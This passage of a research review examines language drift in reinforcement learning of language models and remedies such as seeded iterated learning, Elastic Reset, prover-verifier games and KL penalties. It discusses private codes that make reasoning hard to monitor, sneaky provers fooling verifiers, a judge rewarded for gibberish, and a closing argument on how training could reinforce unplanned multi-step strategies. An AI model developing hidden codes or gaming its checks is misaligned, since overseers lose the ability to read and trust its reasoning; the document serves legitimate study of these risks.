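Here $L_{\text{human}}$ is the imitation loss on human examples, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Lu and colleagues, who call the method supervised self-play, show that minimizing $L_{\text{human}}$ is equivalent to minimizing KL(human text || policy). Like GRPO's usual penalty, this loss does little to stop a policy from adding strange text. If a policy wrote gibberish a tenth of the time and otherwise matched the human examples exactly, this KL divergence would be only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats per text.

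The human examples also tend to use different prompts from the reinforcement learning task. A policy could in principle write good English for the example prompts and a private code for the task. The method relies on shared network parameters to carry natural language over from the examples to the task.

The best-known large model trained with both reinforcement learning and updates on pretraining text is OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Reinforcement learning without these updates had lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Adding them on top of a KL penalty recovered much of the loss and worked better than strengthening the penalty. OpenAI's aim was to preserve abilities, so the result is only indirect evidence about drift in the wording. The method also requires developers to keep the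 pretraining data and do extra computation. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) cites these drawbacks and notes that the method is less common than the KL penalty.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues wanted an anchor that did not depend on a fixed set of human examples, which may be small or only loosely related to the task. In their method, seeded iterated learning, a policy repeatedly learns from a copy of itself that has practiced the task. For a sender that writes messages and a receiver that acts on them, the algorithm is:

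1. Copy the current pair, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for $k_1$ updates.
3. Let the teacher sender write messages for the training inputs, always choosing its most probable next word, and train the student sender to imitate them for $k_2$ updates.
4. Train the student receiver on the new student sender's messages, with that sender frozen.
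5. Return to step 1 with the updated students.

In the French–English–German translation game, the teachers trained for 4,000 updates, but the student sender imitated for only 200. In so few updates, a student learns patterns that recur across many sentences more easily than irregular habits. The idea comes from research on the evolution of human language, in which each generation learns from a limited number of examples.

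Choosing the teacher's most probable word filters the language further. If a teacher would write "child" 60 percent of the time and "punk" 40 percent, the student is trained only on "child". This works only while "punk" is the less likely word, which is one reason not to train the teachers for too long. Lu and colleagues found that intermediate values of $k_1$, the number of teacher training steps, worked best. When they measured the effect of imitation directly, a separate language model usually gave the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's.

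They first tested the method on a game with 3,125 objects. Each object had five properties with five possible values, and the language had one word for each value. After pretraining on 10 objects, the sender chose about 65 percent of words correctly on unfamiliar objects, and the receiver identified about 65 percent of properties. The pair then practiced on 30 other objects. Both scores rose even without an anchor, but the receiver identified more properties than the sender named correctly, so some wrong words had acquired private meanings. Seeded iterated learning gave the highest scores on both measures.

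The translation game was a harder test. The table gives averages over five runs, taken when the German score was highest. The last two columns show the average negative log-probability of the English under a separate language model (lower is better) and how often an image-retrieval model picked the right picture out of twenty.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Negative log-probability | Right picture (%) |
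|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Only the receiver learns | 22.0 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Both learn, no anchor | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7 |
| With human text, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6 |
| With human text, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7 |
| With human text, $\alpha = 5$ | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7 |

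Seeded iterated learning produced the best German without lowering the English score. It made the English more fluent, but no more useful for identifying the picture. Continued training on human text did almost as well with the right weight, though a heavier weight lowered the German score by nearly 3 points.

Some of the sentences were still strange, which the average scores don't show. To describe a man cooking burgers on a black grill, the sender trained with seeded iterated learning wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue", and the one trained on human text wrote "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue". Lu and colleagues found that both still drifted when the captions contained rare words. In a small study, people who could see the French preferred the English from seeded iterated learning to the unanchored sender's 88 percent of the time, but did not significantly prefer it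 to the pretrained model's.

Each student starts from the previous student rather than a fixed model, so drift that survives imitation can accumulate. The same can happen when developers refresh the reference model for a KL penalty. Lu and colleagues tried starting each student from the pretrained model instead, but the task score soon stopped improving. When they switched to ordinary training partway through a run, the English score began to fall sharply.

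### Adding human text to the teacher's training

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, examined how the two anchors fail. Continued training on human text kept the English stable for about 150,000 updates, but then its quality suddenly collapsed. A larger $\alpha$ delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and also lowered the task score. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its sender gave human translations lower probabilities than the sender trained on human text did.

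The combined method adds the human-text loss to the teachers' training, which keeps their messages closer to ordinary English. The student learns only by imitation, so it is not trained on two objectives at once. The combination avoided the late collapse and ended with the highest English BLEU score of the methods compared, with German of similar quality. It also modeled human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, but not as well as continued training on human text.

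The collapse may have come from a conflict between the two losses, since the human examples were TED talks while the task used image captions. Early in training, the updates from the two losses were roughly perpendicular, so neither undid the other. They began to point in opposite directions at about the time the English collapsed, which did not happen with the combined method. This timing does not prove that the conflict caused the collapse. Simply mixing human text into the examples the student imitated worked less well and was very sensitive to the proportions.

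### Resetting the policy's weights

Elastic Reset, the method of Noukhovitch and colleagues, lets the policy drift for a while and then moves its weights back. Throughout training, the algorithm keeps a running average $\bar\theta$ of the policy's weights $\theta$, starting from the weights of the starting model:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

At each reset, it replaces the policy with this average and then sets the average back to the starting model. The network that predicts rewards keeps its weights, which helps the policy recover its performance quickly.

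Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the translation game with larger networks (six-layer transformers) and trained the sender with REINFORCE. The reference model for the KL penalty was a language model trained on English TED talks. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Only the receiver learns | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Both learn, no anchor | 33.2 | 29.6 |
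| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Continued training on human text | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept the English at its original level and lost only 0.3 points of German compared with unanchored training. Seeded iterated learning did worse than unanchored training on both measures, despite extensive tuning and correspondence with its authors, two of whom also worked on Elastic Reset. The original experiments with seeded iterated learning used smaller recurrent networks and passed gradients from the receiver back to the sender instead of using REINFORCE. Either difference might explain the failure, but the method's earlier success does not guarantee that it will work in other setups.

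The resets work well for reasons that are not entirely clear. With $\eta = 0.99$, the starting model's share of the average falls to 37 percent after 100 updates and below 1 percent after 500. The resets came 23,000 updates apart, so according to the formula, the average should have contained only recent, drifted policies. Yet the English score jumped back up at the first reset. Averaging recent weights may undo much of the drift on its own, or the code may have updated the average less often than the formula implies.

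The gains were less clear in a test on film reviews with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611, compared with 0.596 for PPO with a KL penalty, and drifted slightly less. Both differences were within the margin of error, though Elastic Reset had the better trade-off between reward and drift during training. Elastic Reset without a KL penalty worked about as well as PPO with its best KL penalty.

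The largest test used LLaMA-7B, trained to answer technical questions. PPO and Elastic Reset used the same KL penalty. PPO reduced the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt from 11.0 to 7.8 percent, while Elastic Reset left it at 11.0 percent and earned a slightly higher reward. Noukhovitch and colleagues caution that the results depend on when the resets occur, and that they measured success with reward models instead of people. A reset can restore lost abilities, but it does not change the reward, which will favor the same flaws again when training resumes.

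### Training one listener on many tasks

None of these methods directly checks that words keep their meanings. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) tried to stabilize meanings by using the same listener for several tasks.

Their simplest example has an instructor who sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor who pushes a button. The right button is red for a triangle and blue for a square. Let $p$ be the probability that the instructor sends the right words and $q$ the probability that the executor follows their English meaning. Training changes them at the rates

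$$\frac{dp}{dt} = q - \tfrac12, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = p - \tfrac12$$

Suppose $q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.3$, so the executor usually interprets words by their English meanings, but the instructor usually sends the wrong words. The rates are +0.1 for $p$ and −0.2 for $q$, so the executor unlearns the English meanings faster than the instructor learns them. Jacob and colleagues prove that whenever $p + q$ starts below 1, the pair ends up with the two meanings swapped and still gets a perfect score.

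Now add a second task in which red is right for squares and blue for triangles. It has its own instructor, but the executor is shared. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two instructors send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The executor's rate of change becomes

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \left(p_1 - \tfrac12\right) - \left(p_2 - \tfrac12\right) = p_1 - p_2$$

If both instructors start with the same habits, this is zero at first. As long as the executor understands English better than chance, the first instructor learns to send "push red" for triangles and the second learns to send it for squares. Then $p_1$ exceeds $p_2$, and the executor's English improves. The instructors have to adapt to the existing meanings, because changing a meaning to suit one of them would mislead the other.

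Using English still earns no extra reward, since all three agents could swap the two meanings and score just as well. The second task only makes this swap harder to reach when training starts with an executor that already understands some English.

Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor chooses among 500 common human instructions and an executor controls the army. The instructions were always fluent, so only their meanings could drift. Both agents first imitated human players and then trained on wins and losses. In the multitask version, one executor followed three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units were strongest.

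To measure drift, the researchers paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. The multitask executor won 60.7 percent of its games, compared with 48.4 percent for one trained only on the original game. But the multitask executor had also played three times as many games in training. When the single-task executor played that many, it won 59.2 percent. The multitask executor still led it by 2 to 4 points when paired with each of three instructors trained under other rules. Most of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from extra practice.

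The executors' actions also showed less drift after multitask training. For each type of unit, Jacob and colleagues measured the probability that an executor told to build that type built another, then added up these probabilities. The total was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. "Swordman" was especially likely to shift toward "spearman", because spearmen were slightly stronger and an executor gained an advantage by building them when told to build swordmen.

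Large reasoning models usually train on many kinds of problem, so a similar effect could help stabilize their vocabulary. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that reasoning became more monitorable early in RLVR only with suitable data, and that varied tasks and instruction-following examples were especially important. They attribute the gains mainly to less random output and more attention to the prompt, not to stronger reliance on the reasoning text. Their results support using varied data but do not show that it keeps word meanings stable.

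### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

A developer can also reward readability itself. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this for grade-school math with models from the GPT-4 family. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers, with a small KL penalty. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate as training went on.

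The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, which had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and incorrect when it was in its sneaky role. Training alternated between the two models. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including incorrect ones written by earlier sneaky provers, and then the prover trained against the improved verifier.

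Without the sneaky role, the verifier would be an ordinary reward model, and the prover could learn to write any nonsense the verifier accepted. The sneaky prover finds such weaknesses, and its solutions become training examples for the next verifier. Over successive rounds, new attackers usually needed more training to fool the verifier. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 updates.

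The final helpful solutions were as easy for people to judge as those from the starting model, and more often correct. The training used no human judgments of readability. But the prover was only roughly 60 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax".

The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to check. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case. They tested only problems with known answers. A solution that people can judge correctly in 45 seconds may also still use some words oddly.

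### Separating the solution from the explanation

The legibility tax may arise because the model has to write one text for both its own use and its reader's. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models. A solver trains only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a smaller verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong.

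The solver and translator were both 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. On new grade-school math problems, the solver was right on 57.0 percent and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 percent. A single model trained in the older way reached 22.3 percent. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the single model could not reason before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have caused much of the drop in accuracy. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

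This approach avoids the conflict between reward and readability that Sullivan and Koller describe, because nothing restricts the solver's language. For the same reason, it does not make the solver's reasoning easier to monitor. The translation has to reach the same answer, but it can use different reasoning. Some users already translate finished text in a similar way. Sullivan and Koller mention a tool that translates "Claudish", the distinctive style of Anthropic's Claude models, into plain English. It turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge."

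### Rewarding reasoning that another model can continue

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) applied a readability reward directly to the chain of thought. The researchers cut off the policy's reasoning at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of its length, then gave the problem and the partial reasoning to a second model. The policy earned 1 point if the second model reached the right answer, and only 0.1 if the policy reached the right answer itself. The second model was frozen, so it could not learn a private code along with the policy.

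The trained model was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and the reader was a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Test | Before training (%) | Answer reward only (%) | With transfer reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |

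Here the extra reward raised accuracy, so making reasoning more readable need not make a model less accurate, at least at this scale. But the reader was a closely related model, and these scores do not show whether people could follow the reasoning. The reader might also solve easy problems with little help. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that models often did well on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro before they received any of another model's reasoning. When the reader can solve a problem alone, the policy can earn the reward even if its reasoning contributes nothing.

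Simple automatic checks take fewer resources. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a Qwen model with GRPO and no KL penalty, using a program to check the language and format of the reasoning. Format failures fell from 24 to 2.5 percent. The paper also cites an experiment on another small model, in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a consistency reward restored it without reducing accuracy, so the small loss in performance that DeepSeek saw with such a reward is not inevitable. These checks can keep reasoning in the right language, but they can't detect when a model gives an ordinary word a new meaning.

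### What each remedy holds in place

| Remedy | What it anchors | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training on human text | Form and meaning, on the human examples | Drift on other prompts; late collapse when the two losses conflict |
| Seeded iterated learning | Form | Odd wording that survives imitation; gains that did not carry over to a larger model |
| Seeded iterated learning with human text | Form | Shifts in meaning that still sound fluent |
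| Elastic Reset | Weights | Renewed drift between resets |
| One listener for many tasks | Meaning | Shifts that suit every task |
| Prover-verifier training | Form and meaning, as far as the verifier needs them | Lower accuracy; flaws the verifier misses |
| Separate translator | Form and meaning of the explanation | Unreadable reasoning in the solver |
| Transfer reward | Meaning, for the reader model | Text that related models can use but people can't |
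| Language and format checks | Form | New meanings for ordinary words |

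## Cases where training without an anchor stays close to the starting model

Many recent reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty, yet their output is often readable. Moonshot's Kimi models, for example, write fairly ordinary English. Other stages of their training may have helped, but several experiments suggest that a model can stay close to its starting point during reinforcement learning without a penalty.

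### Why developers drop the KL penalty

*DAPO* (March 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B on math problems with whole-number answers, raising its accuracy on AIME 2024 from almost zero to 50 percent. The paper argues that a penalty for moving away from the starting model is unnecessary because a model can move far from it while learning to write long chains of thought. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a recipe for a medical model, states that the policy diverges substantially with or without the penalty.

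Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the KL penalty is unnecessary when a program checks the answers, because such a program, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from the starting model. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use.

Neither argument is a reason to expect readable text. The first relies on the assumption that the policy will move far from the starting model, and the second applies only to the answer, because the program doesn't check the reasoning.

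More recent recipes drop the penalty to improve performance. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement. In TMax, a recipe Lambert worked on for agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. In one other setting, *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) reports that the penalty had no noticeable effect on how training progressed.

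These recipes still need other ways to prevent degenerate text. The DAPO team found that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. Standard GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers. A token in a failed 10,000-token answer therefore gets only a tenth of the weight of a token in a failed 1,000-token answer, so training does little to discourage long, degenerate answers. DAPO gives every token equal weight and penalizes overlong answers.

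DAPO also makes it easier for the model to move toward unlikely text. To encourage exploration, it lets a token's probability rise by 28 percent per round instead of the usual 20. At that rate, a token's probability could go from 0.001 to 0.78 in 27 rounds, compared with about 0.14 under the usual limit.

### How far the policy moves without a penalty

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had the DAPO-trained model write solutions to AIME problems and compared its next-token probabilities with the starting model's at every position. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

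The divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions, and at more than 98 percent for a model trained from the same starting point with a more conservative recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

Where the probabilities did change, training mostly shifted them among tokens that were already plausible under the starting model. The affected tokens included common function words and words used in reasoning. A few of these token choices accounted for the improvement in accuracy. When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the starting model's solutions, accuracy rose toward the trained model's level.

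A small share of token positions can still produce a large total KL divergence. In a 10,000-token solution, 17 percent is 1,700 tokens. If each contributed 0.1 nats, the total would be 170 nats, though the solution could still read as ordinary prose.

Lambert reports a longer run in which OLMo-2-7B trained for about a million episodes with no KL penalty and no prior SFT. KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated while the reward increased, a pattern Lambert considers healthy.

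### RL's Razor

In these cases, the model may change so little because policy gradient methods learn from the policy's own samples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that when many policies solve a task equally well, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model.

"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" describes training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning on math, chemistry questions and tool use, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. Other copies were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and all the models were tested on unrelated tasks. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved at the new task, while the SFT models lost more of theirs. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had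 changed much less from the starting model.

The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model had forgotten. It explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a toy task with handwritten digits, which was small enough to train to completion.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions, two that learned from the policy's own samples and two that learned from fixed texts. In each pair, one method used wrong answers as negative examples and the other didn't. Both methods that used the policy's own samples moved the model less than the fixed-text methods did, whether or not they learned from wrong answers.

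The size of the gap depends on the texts used for SFT. The math examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry examples from GPT-4o, so SFT pulled the model toward other models' writing. In the digit task, SFT on examples chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Training a model on its own correct samples keeps it close to where it started. Suppose the starting model writes correct solution A with probability 0.4 and correct solution B with probability 0.1, and is wrong the rest of the time. If training keeps the correct samples in their original proportions, the new policy writes A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. Of all policies that never make a mistake, this one is closest to the starting model, with a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. SFT on solution B alone would also eliminate mistakes, but would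 move the model ln 10, or 2.3 nats. In general, the closest policy that never makes a mistake is $\ln(1/p)$ nats away, where $p$ is the total starting probability of all correct texts.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient training ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted samples almost exactly and that the family of policies has a convenient mathematical form. They acknowledge that neural networks generally lack this form.

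Ordinary gradient steps can instead move the policy farther than it needs to go. Suppose each text has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. An ordinary gradient step changes the score in proportion to the text's probability times its reward above average. In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B. A's score rises more, so the 4-to-1 ratio between their probabilities grows and the policy narrows toward A, a solution that was already common.

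These results are compatible with the proof by Sullivan and Koller that only SFT puts an upper limit on drift. The proof concerns how much drift each objective allows, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much occurred in practice. Sullivan and Koller also note that an SFT run may drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

### Why a preference for nearby solutions is not a ceiling

Shenfeld and colleagues write that learning from the model's own samples limits it to outputs the base model already gives non-negligible probability. This is true of the first update, but later updates use samples from a policy that has already changed. The policy in the 20-token example reached a text with a starting probability of $10^{-60}$ in this way.

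The theorem doesn't limit how far the model moves either, because it concerns the closest policy among those with a perfect score, and even that policy can be far from the starting model. The distance is 1.4 nats if the starting model solves a problem a quarter of the time, 13.8 nats if it succeeds one time in a million, and 138 nats if the probability is $10^{-60}$. Training would almost certainly need partial rewards to cover the last distance.

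The preference for nearby solutions therefore matters mainly when many correct answers earn the same reward, in which case training tends to favor those the starting model already writes. It does not stop the policy from moving toward stranger text if that text scores higher at every stage, as in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task without a penalty.

### Does RLVR only sharpen existing abilities?

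If the starting model can already solve a problem occasionally, training may only need to make those solutions more common. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each attempt, its chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

A model with $s = 0.01$ solves the problem 1 percent of the time in one attempt, 72 percent of the time within 128 attempts, and almost always within 1,024. If training raises $s$ to 0.5, accuracy on the first attempt rises to 50 percent, but pass@1,024 barely changes. If training instead taught the model to solve problems it had almost no chance of solving before, the trained model would stay ahead even at large $k$.

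In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting models, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

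Lucky guesses could inflate the starting models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. At least one solution had valid reasoning for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The starting model also gave high probabilities to the tokens in the trained model's solutions. This is direct evidence that the wording had not become strange, although it comes from only two problems.

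Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can do. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" and checked its own work before the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero.

The main challenge to this conclusion comes from Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, who introduced a prolonged training method called ProRL in 2025. They argue that long training on varied tasks can produce new reasoning abilities. ProRL uses a moving anchor. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it keeps a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which also uses prolonged training, notes that the case for dropping the penalty often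 applies to base models that have not yet had supervised fine-tuning.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The table shows examples of the different patterns it found.

| Task | Attempts | Starting model (%) | ProRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph coloring | 1 | 12 | 96 |
| Hard graph coloring | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
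| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3 | 83.3 |

Across all the questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved 2,388. The seven other trained models that Wu and colleagues examined also lost more questions than they gained. On a few kinds of puzzle, though, ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model even at the largest number of attempts.

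Those gains are evidence of new abilities, but they don't necessarily mean that the model moved far from the starting model. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95 percent confidence. That is far higher than the $10^{-60}$ probability of the texts in the example.

The losses can also count as drift under Sullivan and Koller's broad definition. On AIME questions that only the starting model could solve, ProRL assigned lower probabilities than the starting model did to solutions written by other language models.

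*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues, arguing that a curriculum, in which the choice of problems guides learning, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base version. Prakash and Buvanesh's model, which solved large graphs only after training on smaller ones, is a simple example.

The pass@k tests also cover only fairly small models. Sullivan and Koller credit scaling up reinforcement learning for much of the recent progress of the largest models, which have solved long-standing mathematical problems. Nobody has published a test of how many attempts the starting models for these systems would have needed to solve the same problems.

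### What makes drift large or small

An exact reward removes one major cause of drift, because nonsense without a correct answer gets no reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged the answers in math training instead. The policy learned to write a single "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted, and training eventually collapsed. If a flawed judge rewards partly strange text more than ordinary text, a series of small changes leads the policy to nonsense.

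Sullivan and Koller expect more drift on tasks the starting model can't do, but if a task is so hard that most batches contain no correct answer, the model barely changes. They give this as the reason Gemma drifted less than Llama. If they are right, drift should be greatest on tasks that are hard but still learnable.

A second learning agent can also cause drift, because it can adapt to new meanings. Longer training gives these changes more time to accumulate. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 kept falling as training continued. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) followed training for up to 1,000 steps and reports that a model can collapse late in a run, when its output suddenly becomes much more random. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about ten times as many updates, so short experiments may miss problems that appear in large runs.

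### What strange text implies about distant strategies

Degenerate text is the clearest case of a policy learning to write something its starting model almost never would. It is less clear whether this means training could also produce long, coherent strategies that the starting model would almost never have tried.

Reinforcement learning without an anchor could move a policy toward behavior its starting model found unlikely, even though training can only reinforce what the policy samples. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, the policy came to produce gibberish, and nobody had designed a series of rewards to lead it there.

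Private codes strengthen the argument because they are organized and useful. When "punk" came to mean "child", two networks had to change together, and their new convention worked. Sullivan and Koller take a similar view. They treat language drift as one kind of novel behavior and expect the same training pressures to produce both new wording and new ways of solving problems.

The argument is strongest for training on many tasks. A model might learn the parts of a strategy on different tasks and then combine them, much as Prakash and Buvanesh's model built on what it had learned from the smaller graphs. Rewards that seem unrelated to the final strategy could still prepare the model for it.

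Opponents of this view accept that a policy can move far from its starting model, but argue that gibberish is unusually easy to reach. Each odd token can raise the score on its own. There may be an enormous number of high-scoring nonsense texts, and training needs to find only one. Private codes can also develop gradually, with a reward at every stage.

A long plan may offer no such path. Suppose it has ten steps, the starting model takes each one with probability 0.05, and only the complete plan earns a reward. The chance of completing it is about $10^{-13}$, so even a billion attempts would have only about a 1-in-10,000 chance of including a success. If an unfinished plan also interferes with the assigned task, training will make the plan's steps rarer.

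Liu and colleagues make the same point about math problems, where reinforcement learning can't improve a starting model that never samples a correct answer. The all-or-nothing version of the movie-quotation experiment also fits this argument.

Both arguments rely on the same mechanism, so the disagreement is about how often training rewards parts of a strategy. Gibberish shows that a series of small rewards can move a model very far from where it started, but it is weak evidence about whether such a series leads to any particular plan.

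The calculation for the ten-step plan also assumes that the model chooses each step independently, but a capable model can write down a plan and then follow it. Suppose it writes the plan once in 10,000 attempts and then takes each of the ten steps with probability 0.9. It will complete the plan about 35 times in a million attempts, often enough for a long training run to find and reinforce it even without partial reward. Such a plan is closer to the starting model than gibberish is, and the model could learn it without changing how it uses words.
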